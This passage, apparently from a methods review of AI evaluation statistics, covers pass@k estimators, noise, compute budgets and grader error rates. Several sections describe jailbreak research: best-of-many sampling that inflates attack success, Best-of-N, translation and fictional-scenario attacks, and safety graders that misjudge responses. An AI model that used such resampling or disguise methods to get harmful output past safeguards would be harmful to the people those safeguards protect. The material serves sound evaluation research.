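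The with-replacement estimate of 64% in the bottom row equals the true value, unlike the estimate of 100%, but only when exactly one attempt succeeds. If p is 1/16, all 16 attempts fail 36% of the time, making the estimate zero, while a second or third success raises it by much less than the first. The with-replacement estimate therefore averages 48%.

The standard estimator is unbiased, but its variance is high when k is close to n. When k = n = 16, the estimate for one task is always 0 or 100%, with a standard deviation of 48 points if p is 1/16. At k = 8, the estimator averages over 12,870 overlapping groups, and the standard deviation falls to 33 points. Drawing the groups with replacement gives a standard deviation of 38 points at k = 16, and the total error for a single task is smaller than the standard estimator's, even including the bias.

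The standard estimator is much more accurate when results are averaged over many tasks. For 100 such tasks, the standard deviation of its average is 4.8 points. The other estimator's average varies a little less but is still 16 points too low, because averaging over tasks reduces variance but not bias. Running more than k attempts per task reduces the variance. Bjarnason and colleagues, for example, estimated pass@5 from ten attempts per task.

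Sampling with replacement overestimates pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, even though it underestimates pass@k. If 15 of 16 attempts succeed, it gives a pass^16 of (15/16)^16, or 36%, while the standard estimator gives zero. A paper that samples with replacement for both scores will therefore tend to understate the gap between them.

### Intervals for a handful of attempts

Neither estimator measures how uncertain a result is. For a single task, a tester can use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval. Its lower end is the value of p at which the tester would see at least the observed number of successes 2.5% of the time. Its upper end is the value of p at which the tester would see at most that number 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true p in at least 95% of repeated tests, however few the attempts.

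For one success in 16 attempts, the interval for p runs from 0.2% to 30%. Pass@16 increases with p, so the task's pass@16 could be anywhere from 2.5% to 99.7%. The standard estimate of 100% and the with-replacement estimate of 64% could both come from a task that the model would nearly always fail in 16 attempts. With no successes in 16, the interval for p runs from 0 to 21%. These wide intervals matter most in tests of skills such as cyberattack, where one success in a few runs may settle a judgement.

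The more familiar interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails here. For one success in 16 it runs from −6% to 18%, and for no successes it has zero width, which wrongly implies that success is impossible. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) warn against it for this reason and propose a Bayesian interval instead.

### Is pass@k less stable than average accuracy?

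Their method starts from a uniform prior, meaning that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the test. After c successes in n attempts, Bayes' rule gives a beta distribution for p with mean (c + 1)/(n + 2). For one success in 16, the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 1.5% to 29%, close to the exact interval. If a grader uses more than two categories, such as correct, partly correct and refused, a Dirichlet distribution replaces the beta. Averaging over the tasks gives a score μ for the whole benchmark, with a standard deviation σ.

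To compare two models, Hariri and colleagues divide the gap between their scores by the combined uncertainty:

z = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

A z of 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence that the model with the higher score is really better, and models separated by a smaller z share a rank. A simpler rule is to declare no winner while the two intervals overlap. When both models have the same σ, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only at a z of 2.77, so the simpler rule would leave many well-supported differences undecided.

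They tested the approach on 20 language models and four sets of contest mathematics problems, with 80 attempts per problem. For eleven of the models, they counted how many attempts per problem the ranking needed to match the one from all 80 and stay that way. On one contest, ranking by the Bayesian score took 44 attempts on average, and the best of the pass@k scores took about 70. On another, the figures were 27 and 49. On the other two, the pass@k rankings often did not stabilize within 80 attempts. Many models were nearly tied even after 80 attempts, and at 95% confidence the 20 models shared eleven ranks on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

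Hariri and colleagues prove that, with a uniform prior and equal numbers of attempts, their score always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, the usual estimate of pass@1. The Bayesian method therefore adds an uncertainty interval but doesn't change the ranking. The prior also pulls scores towards 50%, especially when attempts are few. A model that failed 30 tasks on one attempt each would score 33%, which doesn't affect its rank but would be a poor estimate of a dangerous capability.

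The reference ranking also favours average accuracy, because it is based on average accuracy over 80 attempts. Models' pass@k curves can cross, so some mismatches with that ranking may reflect real differences between pass@1 and pass@8, which more attempts would not remove. The researchers' simulation with biased coins has a known true ranking, but that ranking is also by average success. The simulation does show how many attempts are needed to compare close models. For two simulated models with true averages of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions, 80 attempts per question ranked them correctly 84% of the time, and reaching 95% took about 200 attempts per question.

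Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *MaP*. They wanted a steadier measure of a model's progress during pretraining, the first stage of training on text. They trained twelve small models in different ways, ranked them, gave them all the same further training and ranked them again. Half of the 66 pairs changed order when the ranking used one answer per question, generated by choosing the most probable token at every step, compared with 23% when it used pass@16.

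They also tested copies of a larger model saved at successive points in pretraining, and measured how consistently scores rose as training went on, on a scale where 1 means a rise at every step. On harder mathematics problems, the figure was 0.39 with one answer per question and 0.47 with pass@4. On multiple-choice questions pass@k did worse, which they attribute to lucky guesses.

Part of this benefit comes from using more answers. Average accuracy over the same four answers is a fairer comparison, and it already scored 0.42 on the harder mathematics. Pass@4 tracked training time slightly better than that average on three of the four mathematics and coding tests, and worse on the fourth. For the twelve small models, Wang, Tian and colleagues used the same 16 answers per question to calculate pass@k at k = 1 (average accuracy), 2, 4, 8 and 16. The share of reversed pairs fell with every increase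 in k, so using more answers cannot explain the whole drop from 50% to 23%.

The rest depends on where the models differ. Their formula for the variance of the pass@k estimator is approximately

k²(1 − p)^(2(k − 1)) × p(1 − p)/n

where p(1 − p)/n is the variance of average accuracy from the same n attempts. When p is 0.05 and k is 16, the extra factor makes the standard deviation about seven times as large. But a small improvement in p also raises pass@16 by about seven times as much, so on tasks of equal difficulty neither score is much better at telling two models apart. When p is 0.5, pass@16 is already almost 100% and hardly moves, so it ignores both the noise and the progress on such tasks.

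Pass@k therefore gives steadier comparisons when models differ mainly on tasks they seldom solve. That is plausible early in training, when further training may turn occasional successes into regular ones. Average accuracy is better for judging which model succeeds more often per attempt, which is the question Hariri and colleagues asked. A tester who needs pass@k because an attacker can retry has to accept its noise and make more attempts.

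### Noise from reruns and noise from the choice of tasks

All of these repeated runs used the same tasks each time. They show how much a score would change if someone ran the same test again, but a benchmark is usually meant to stand for a larger class of problems, and a different 500 problems would also have given a different score. If the tasks are a random sample of that class, with m tasks and n attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

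(variance of p between tasks) / m + (average of p(1 − p)) / (m × n)

The first term is noise from the choice of tasks, and the second is noise from reruns. Running more attempts per task reduces only the second, while adding more tasks reduces both.

DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on 500 tasks, which gives one full run a standard error of 2.1 points from rerun variation and the choice of tasks combined. Reruns on the same tasks had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which leaves roughly another 1.5 for the choice of tasks. Averaging ten full runs cuts the rerun part to 0.5 points, but the total falls only to 1.6. Making the same number of attempts on 5,000 different tasks, one per task, would reduce the total to 0.7.

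A tester who pooled the 5,000 outcomes from ten full runs and treated them as independent would calculate a binomial interval of about 1.3 points either side of the average. That is wider than the 0.9 points needed for the model's score on these 500 tasks, and much narrower than the 3.1 needed for its score on the wider class of tasks. The Bayesian intervals of Hariri and colleagues account only for variation between reruns, so with enough attempts they would shrink towards zero even on a test of 30 questions.

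Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes much of the task noise, because the luck they share cancels out. If both agents had the variation estimated for DeepSWE-preview, and their success probabilities had a correlation of 0.9 across tasks, the task noise in the difference between their scores would be 0.7 points with the same 500 tasks and 2.1 points with separate sets of 500. Jarmak recommends paired comparisons on the same tasks. The five-task example above used one, but its conclusion applies only to those five tasks.

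The remaining 0.7 points of task noise still matter when the gain is small. Nine full runs per agent give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. To show that the new agent is also better at similar problems outside the benchmark, the tester has to include the task noise, and the chance drops to about 54%. More reruns would raise that chance somewhat, but only adding new tasks would reduce the task noise.

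## Experiments that change the number of attempts

Running the same system again under the same rules shows how noisy its score is. Researchers measure how much extra attempts add to a score by keeping the model fixed and changing the number of attempts, or by keeping the total budget fixed and changing how the model uses it.

### From one attempt to 250

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports the best-known early experiment. Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open coding model, 250 independent attempts at each of the 300 software problems in SWE-bench Lite, which are similar to those in SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%, from a system that combined two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

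Scoring 56% against 43% does not make DeepSeek's model better at programming, because a developer could reach 56% only by running all 250 proposed fixes for each issue through the unit tests, while the 43% requires no such check.

Five attempts solved 29.6% of the issues, compared with the 58% they would have solved if every issue had been equally hard. Most of the later gain came from issues that the model solved only rarely. Between one attempt and 250, the score rose by an average of about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts. A developer who allowed an old model 10 attempts and a new one 100 would report a gain of roughly that size even if the two models were identical.

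Extra attempts are still useful to someone who can check the results. With the same scaffold, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for the whole set. One attempt per issue solved 24.0% of the issues for $39 with GPT-4o, and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of solving a problem on a single attempt. Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from the older Pythia family, some of them larger than Gemma-2B, solved none with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained less code.

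### The best of many against a single response

Chouldechova and colleagues varied the number of attempts to find out why one method of getting harmful responses from a model had seemed so much better than another. In the original comparison, Huang and colleagues (2023) sampled 392 responses per request with the new method, eight from each of 49 sampling settings (such as different temperatures), but only one with the other method. They concluded that the new method was more effective and that some settings leave a model more vulnerable than others.

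To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the number of responses, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. They did this for two Llama 2 chat models, which gave about 240,000 responses per model. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly every setting, and the only exceptions were at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

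The success rates for individual requests explain the difference. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many requests and rose slightly from near zero for others. The average hardly changed, but evening out the chance of success across requests raises any best-of-many score, as it did for model A in the earlier example. The settings therefore raised the reported success rate mainly because the testers counted the best of many responses.

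Huang and colleagues used a separate scoring model to pick one response from the 392, and the grader judged only that response. When Chouldechova and colleagues let the grader itself pick, the success rate was only modestly higher. So an attacker with a similar scoring model would lose little by not knowing which response had succeeded, unlike the users in Brown and colleagues' mathematics experiment. But Huang and colleagues trained the scorer and the grader in the same way on similar data, so the two may make the same mistakes.

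A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of attempts. The rival method produced 500 candidate prompts for each request, but the testers used only the last. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest using 392 of the prompts and counting a request as a success if at least one of those works.

Chouldechova and colleagues found the same imbalance in an evaluation of 17 attack methods on eight models by Chu and colleagues (2024). Each attack method had about 50 attempts per request, but the baseline, the unmodified request, had one. For the smaller Llama 2 chat model, the baseline success rate was 31% and the best method's was 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model each unmodified request 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Most of the 17 methods had scored below 60% on this model.

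At face value, repetition alone accounts for 52 of the 57 points by which the best method beat the baseline. This split is approximate, because the two teams used different graders and because such a high temperature makes the output much more random. The 83% is also a poor measure of danger, since many of the 160 requests were fairly innocent. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, answering seven might break them, and answering two would clearly be allowed.

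Two papers that report the best of 50 prompts may measure different things. Suppose one prompt works on half of the requests and another works on the other half. The best single prompt has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both on every request succeeds every time. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for the first score and others use it for the second.

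### Comparing methods at equal cost

Many techniques for improving a model's reasoning make it write several drafts, criticise its own work or argue with copies of itself. Like attack methods, these techniques need a baseline with the same number of attempts, because the model could have used the extra tokens to try the question again.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared seven methods with a majority vote that used the same average number of tokens. In a majority vote, the model answers a question several times and its most common answer counts. Mirzaei drew 16 answers to every question and used them to calculate the accuracy of a vote among any smaller number of answers. This gave a curve of accuracy against tokens generated, from which Mirzaei read off the vote's accuracy at each method's average token count. The experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion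 parameters, and 150 questions each from a school-level and a competition-level mathematics test.

The table gives the results for the largest model on the competition problems.

| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Majority vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 543 | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Criticise and rewrite, three rounds | 2,627 | 66.7% | 73.0% |
| Reflect and retry, three rounds | 3,206 | 63.3% | 73.5% |
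| Write eight answers and pick one | 4,335 | 71.3% | 73.7% |

A developer who compared the last method with a single answer would report a gain of 4.6 points. But the method used eight times as many tokens as a single answer, and a vote using the same number of tokens as the method scored 2.4 points higher (95% confidence interval from 6.2 points higher to 1.2 points lower). The 4.6-point gain over one answer may be real, but the comparison with the vote gives no evidence that the model's picking helped.

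Mirzaei made 36 such comparisons across all models and tests. The method did significantly worse than the vote in ten of them and significantly better in none, and the other 26 were inconclusive. These results correct for the number of methods tried on each model and test. With a stricter correction for all 36 comparisons together, only two of the ten remain significant.

The experiment's failure to find a better method does not rule one out. With 150 questions, it could usually detect only differences of at least five or six points, so it may have missed smaller benefits. Mirzaei also capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long solutions before the answer and hurt single-answer methods more than votes. When Mirzaei kept only the questions on which every method gave a readable answer, picking from eight went from 2.4 points behind the vote to a significant 2.7 points ahead on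 the largest model's competition problems. Those questions were easier, so neither analysis is clearly right.

In the clearest result, which reused the same eight answers, letting the model choose among them scored lower than taking the most common answer in all six combinations of model and test. The gap was 5 to 17 points for the two smaller models and 1 to 2 points for the largest, where it could be chance. The gap was smaller for the largest model because its choice more often matched the most common answer. When the two differed and one was right, it was still usually the most common answer.

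With the smallest model, Reflexion also got a good score without ever retrying. Reflexion has the model retry whenever it judges its own answer to be wrong, but this model judged all of its answers to be right, so its score was that of a single answer. The table shows a version that Mirzaei forced to retry. Testers should therefore check how often the model used an elicitation method before crediting the method with a gain.

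For tests of dangerous capabilities, repeated plain attempts are often a stronger control than a majority vote. An agent trying to break into a computer can usually tell when it has succeeded, so one success in k attempts is enough. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, and a new tool raises this to 20% but makes each attempt cost five times as much. Five attempts without the tool cost the same as one with it and succeed at least once 23% of the time, so an attacker with a fixed budget would do slightly better without the tool.

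Some methods outperform independent sampling even with the same number of agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave a model with 27 billion parameters a budget of 100 agents on 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and exploit development. The best result from ten teams of ten cooperating agents beat the best result from 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. If the two arrangements were equally good, teams would do at least this well only about 2% of the time. The comparison equalises the number of agents but not necessarily the number of tokens, since agents in a team also have to read one another's messages.

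### Longer runs and more submissions

A tester who uses the whole budget on short attempts can also underestimate a model. If an agent needs at least 12 million tokens to break into a system, it will fail every run that the tester stops at 10 million, no matter how many runs there are.

For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Irregular to rerun some of their private hacking tests with much larger token budgets than usual. The models could not solve about 8% of AISI's tasks until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per run. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a tester with a small budget could miss abilities that an attacker could easily afford to use.

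That 8% is about six of the 71 hacking tasks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), AISI's technical paper on the subject. AISI ran each model five times on each task. If a model could solve a task within 10 million tokens in 20% of its runs, there would still be a 33% chance that none of the five runs did so. Some of the six tasks may therefore have gone unsolved within that limit by chance, and not need the larger budget. AISI acknowledges that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely.

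In a separate comparison of older and newer models, McFadyen and colleagues guarded against lucky successes by counting a task as solvable only if a model succeeded in at least two of five runs. A model with a 5% chance of success per run has a 2% chance of meeting that standard, but a 23% chance of succeeding at least once. Newer models could solve more tasks by this standard on all six benchmarks in the comparison, so one-off successes do not explain their advantage.

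The same team tested three ways of spending more tokens on five benchmarks outside hacking, using six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They let each run continue beyond the usual token limit, let the model submit more than one answer during a run, and compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same total budget. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Raising the token limit | More submissions in a run | Ten short runs instead of one long run |
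|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

These gains can't be added together because they overlap: a longer run also leaves room for more submissions. The gains in the first column also depend on the usual token limit, which was already about 7 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the token budget rises from 1 million to 10 million.

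The gains from more submissions come partly from the scoring rule. In half of the runs, the model received no feedback on whether an answer was correct, but McFadyen and colleagues still counted the run as a success if any of its answers was right. This is pass@k within a single run. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

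In the other half, the model learned after each submission whether it was right. With this feedback, extra submissions added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9 without it. An attacker who can see whether an exploit works gets this kind of feedback, while someone asking an expert question usually does not. The 25-point figure is therefore misleading for threats where the user can't check each attempt.

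Splitting the budget into short runs helped most on questions the model could answer without tools. On the other three benchmarks, ten short runs overtook one long run only near the largest budget tested, because each short run needs enough tokens to make progress. The newest models gained least from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of them did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The sample had only 12 problems, however, so the average gain of 2.8 points is about a third of a problem.

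Longer runs can also change estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, in hours of skilled human work. For the best models on its hacking tasks, the estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. Across models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget because newer models make better use of extra tokens. If a tester gave old models the small budget and new models the large one, the reported trend would reflect both better models and the larger budget.

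AISI also tested seven models on two simulated computer networks, one of which takes 32 steps to attack. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the 32-step network still rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, an improvement that cannot come from a larger budget. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, was the first to complete both networks.

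Longer runs eventually lose their advantage over independent restarts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the two using Elo ratings, as in chess. If one side makes ten times as many independent attempts as the other, and the side with the best single result wins, the larger side wins with odds of ten to one, because each attempt is equally likely to be the best. Those odds correspond to a gap of 400 Elo points, so restarting gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The four agent systems in the study kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but beyond a certain budget their gains fell below that rate, and fresh starts became the better use of tokens.

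*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that the performance of ten leading models levelled off in long runs. Parallel attempts helped less than they could have because the models often failed to pick the correct answer from their own attempts. AISI's hacking tests avoid this selection problem because the agent learns when it has succeeded. AISI's results are strong evidence against using small budgets for such tasks, but weaker evidence for tasks where nobody can easily check the answer.

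### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Large numbers of attempts are also central to a dispute about reinforcement learning, which gives many recent models much of their skill at mathematics and programming. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and training raises the probability of those that an automatic checker accepts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with the base models they started from, at many values of k. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models often caught up or overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues argued that this training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

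In the earlier example, the training that turned model B into model A likewise raised the score for one attempt but left the model unable to solve some tasks at all.

The way the training works makes such losses plausible. In a common version, each answer's effect on the model is proportional to

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of rewards in the group

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At p = 0.5%, this happens in 96% of groups of eight. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* adds that training may commit the model to a wrong approach before the rare correct one has turned up.

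*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives direct evidence that training can make a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. The researchers selected 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Its average success rate per attempt was 23.5%, so one more attempt at each problem would have solved about seven of them without any training. But in a longer training run, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% even when the scoring ignored answer format, which the researchers consider a modest gain in reasoning.

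One objection to Yue and colleagues' argument is that pass@256 is a poor test of ability. *Beyond Pass@k* points out that many mathematics problems have few plausible numerical answers, so a model may guess the right one with enough attempts. An untrained model with more varied guesses could then catch up to a trained one without being able to reason through more problems.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) raises a different objection, that a fall in average pass@256 may hide new abilities. Once a model solves a problem even occasionally, its pass@256 on that problem is already close to 100%, so further training on it can hardly raise the score but can still lower scores on other problems. When the researchers followed individual problems through training, some that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others it had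 solved before became unsolved.

Some of that movement would occur without training. If a model solves a problem on 0.2% of attempts, it fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time. If the unchanged model is tested twice, the problem has a 24% chance of going from unsolved to solved and the same chance of the reverse. The researchers include an analysis of this sampling noise, which is necessary for any count of newly solved problems.

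A method that raises the whole curve would be better evidence of new ability. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 points, in line with Yue and colleagues' results. Cai and colleagues then used 256 attempts per problem to find problems at the edge of each model's ability, and gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models.

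The gain suggests that training can extend what a model solves in 256 attempts. It does not suggest that rewards alone can do this, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model had not found. The results also may not carry over from models of this size to the largest ones, whose developers can train for much longer. Developers could also reward the model for success in a group of attempts instead of for each answer separately, as *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) proposes. This would train the model directly for a higher pass@k.

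Even if Yue and colleagues are right, training that only makes existing abilities more reliable can make a model more dangerous. Suppose it raises the success rate of an attack from 0.5% to 50% per run. At $10 a run, the average cost of a success falls from $2,000 to $20. Pass@256 rises only from 72% to 100%, which greatly understates the change for an attacker who can afford just a few runs.

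## Grader errors and lucky guesses

All of these experiments depend on a grader to decide which attempts succeeded. False successes add up over repeated attempts, so even a small error rate can give a high score to a model that can't do the task.

### How false successes add up

Let f be the chance that the grader accepts a failed attempt. If a model fails K times and the grader's errors are independent, the grader rejects all K attempts with probability (1 − f)^K. The chance of at least one false success is therefore

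1 − (1 − f)^K

which is the formula for pass@k with f in place of p. If f is 1%, the chance is 63% after 100 attempts. A grader that correctly rejects 99% of failures would thus credit a model with 63% of a set of tasks, none of which it can solve.

If the grader wrongly passes only 0.1% of failed attempts (f = 0.1%), a model that gets 20 attempts per task will receive false credit for about 2% of the tasks it fails to solve, which hardly changes an average score. But suppose a developer has promised to act if the model solves any one of 50 dangerous tasks. The grader then checks 1,000 attempts, and even if all of them fail, there is a 63% chance that it will pass at least one and trigger the promised action.

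A model that sometimes succeeds gets a mixture of real and false successes. If s is the chance that the grader accepts a real success, it accepts a share

r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

of all attempts. The table shows the effect on a single task when s is 100% and f is 1%.

| Per-attempt probability p | Chance of a real success in 100 attempts | Chance that the grader reports a success | Share of accepted attempts that are false |
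|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 67% | 91% |
| 1% | 63% | 87% | 50% |
| 10% | over 99% | over 99% | 8% |

Grader errors matter most on the hardest tasks, where a dangerous capability would first appear. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that the more attempts a task needs before the grader accepts an answer, the larger the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers found the same trend, but language models doing the same check underestimated the errors.

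Missed successes affect pass@k less, because a model that can solve the task will probably succeed again. They add up in pass^k, which requires every attempt to succeed. If a model succeeds every time and the grader misses 1% of successes, all 100 of 100 attempts will be graded as successes only 37% of the time.

A tester who knows both error rates can solve the equation for p:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

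*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives this correction and shows that it also applies to human graders. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, and graders recognise 95% of successes but accept 2% of failures. They will report a success rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true rate.

The correction works poorly for rare successes because f, the grader's false acceptance rate, is hard to measure precisely enough. If a grader wrongly accepts one of 100 known failures, the exact 95% interval for f runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 known failures with no false acceptances.

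### When a grader repeats its mistakes

Grader errors are often correlated. A faulty unit test, for example, may accept the same wrong program every time. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that four earlier analyses of noisy graders in reinforcement learning assumed that errors were independent.

Suppose one task in 1,000 has a test that accepts everything, and the tests for all other tasks are perfect. The average f is still 0.1%, but the rule about 50 dangerous tasks now fires falsely only 5% of the time instead of 63%. When it does, all 20 attempts at the faulty task appear to succeed. A tester who sees 20 successes out of 20 will probably trust the result, and repeating the run will give the same answer.

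For a fixed average f, differences in f between tasks can only reduce the expected share of tasks that a model falsely appears to solve, because of the same bend in the curve that makes the shortcut for pass@k too high. But this assumes that f stays constant across attempts. If a search method uses the grader's scores to choose its next attempt, it may learn what the grader wrongly accepts, which would raise f.

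Running the same grader repeatedly removes only the random part of its error. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 gradings instead of using one raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 gradings would have been right about 98% of the time. The researchers attribute the small gain from later gradings to biases that the gradings share on harder examples.

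Using several graders may not help much either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety graders and found types of request on which they agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. Three of the graders had overall accuracies between 51% and 59%, but each was right only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that the other three had all misjudged. If the graders' errors had been independent, each one's accuracy on those responses would have been about the same as its overall accuracy.

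### Checking safety graders against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* examines how often safety graders are wrong. It sent 100 harmful requests to four open models using five methods, ranging from asking directly to automated searches for a prompt that works. StrongREJECT, a widely used grading model, scored the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those it had marked as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 and hired outside labellers for the other 4,272. The outside labellers had to pass a ten-example quiz, and a review of 90 of their assignments found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful.

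People judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses (22%) to be harmful, according to the paper's counts, though the percentages printed beside those counts appear to be swapped. The researchers then tested the four other graders on a set of responses that was half harmful and half harmless. On average, these graders did only slightly better than chance. One correctly classified 45% of one model's responses to direct requests and 58% of another's.

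The graders would probably do better on a random sample of responses. This sample left out everything that StrongREJECT had marked as harmless, including plain refusals, which are easy to grade. Without those responses, the labels also can't show how many harmful ones StrongREJECT missed. But when one flagged response is enough to count a request as a success, the score depends on the flagged responses.

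The researchers corrected for grader errors by multiplying each method's attack success rate by the grader's precision for that method, which is the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from first place to last. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request and keeps the response that a grader rates as most harmful, so the grader has many chances to be wrong.

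Multiplying a method's apparent success rate by the grader's precision can overcorrect. Suppose one method appears to succeed on 80% of requests with a precision of 25%, and another on 60% with a precision of 70%. Multiplying gives 20% and 42%, which reverses the ranking. But if the first method produced five flagged responses for each apparent success, and the grader's errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the five was harmful would be 1 − 0.75^5, or 76%. The first method's corrected rate would then be 61%, which puts it ahead again. Errors on the same request are probably correlated, so its true rate is likely between 20% and 61%.

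The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that repeated sampling still exposes real safety failures after correcting for grader precision, so extra attempts do more than add grading errors.

A response that people confirm as a success may still not be dangerous. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model had complied, and they could count a response as harmful even if its instructions would not work. This standard is reasonable for testing whether a model refuses, but it provides only weak evidence of how much the response would help a criminal.

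### How the choice of grader changes a result

Nguyen and colleagues sent each unchanged request 100 times and got a success rate of 100% with a keyword check, 80% with a classifier trained on human preferences, and 50% with a language model. The keyword check and the language model used different definitions of success, which helps explain the gap between their rates. One author also read through the responses and put the rate at about 42%, but this was an informal check without fixed criteria.

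A response that misunderstands the request can pass the keyword check. This happened when the researchers translated requests into less widely spoken languages and translated the answers back. Across three models, this method's success rate was 96.0% under the keyword check, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the language-model grader. It ranked first of eight methods under the keyword check and the classifier, but last under the language-model grader. For one model, 31 of the 50 responses chosen for grading only translated the request back into English.

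The language model was not always the strictest grader. For a method based on fictional scenarios, it counted 37.3% of cases as successes, while the classifier counted none. Without reliable human labels, we cannot tell how much of this disagreement comes from grading errors and how much from different definitions of success.

Nguyen and colleagues also changed how many responses two methods could use. At first, the fictional-scenario method had one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while a method that repeatedly rewrites the request had up to 25 and succeeded on 64%. When both had at most five, the fictional-scenario method succeeded on 66% and the rewriting method on 16%. The ranking therefore depends on the test's rules, but the results don't show how much of the reversal comes from the number of responses, because the rewriting method also went from five separate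 searches to one.

In October 2026, the industry group MLCommons reported that the grader for its large safety benchmark wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). The grader combines several language models. MLCommons had tuned it to miss few unsafe responses, which tends to increase false alarms.

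That choice may suit a test with one response per prompt, as in this benchmark, but it would work very badly for a test that allows many. If the errors were independent, a perfectly safe model would have a 99% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in ten responses.

The grader's published error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. A grader that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of unsafe ones must flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, but this one flagged only 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses to disguised ones. Using the published rates to correct the benchmark's results would therefore give a negative number of unsafe responses. The rates came from 859 responses to disguised requests, which are harder to grade, and the benchmark probably contained many more easy refusals.

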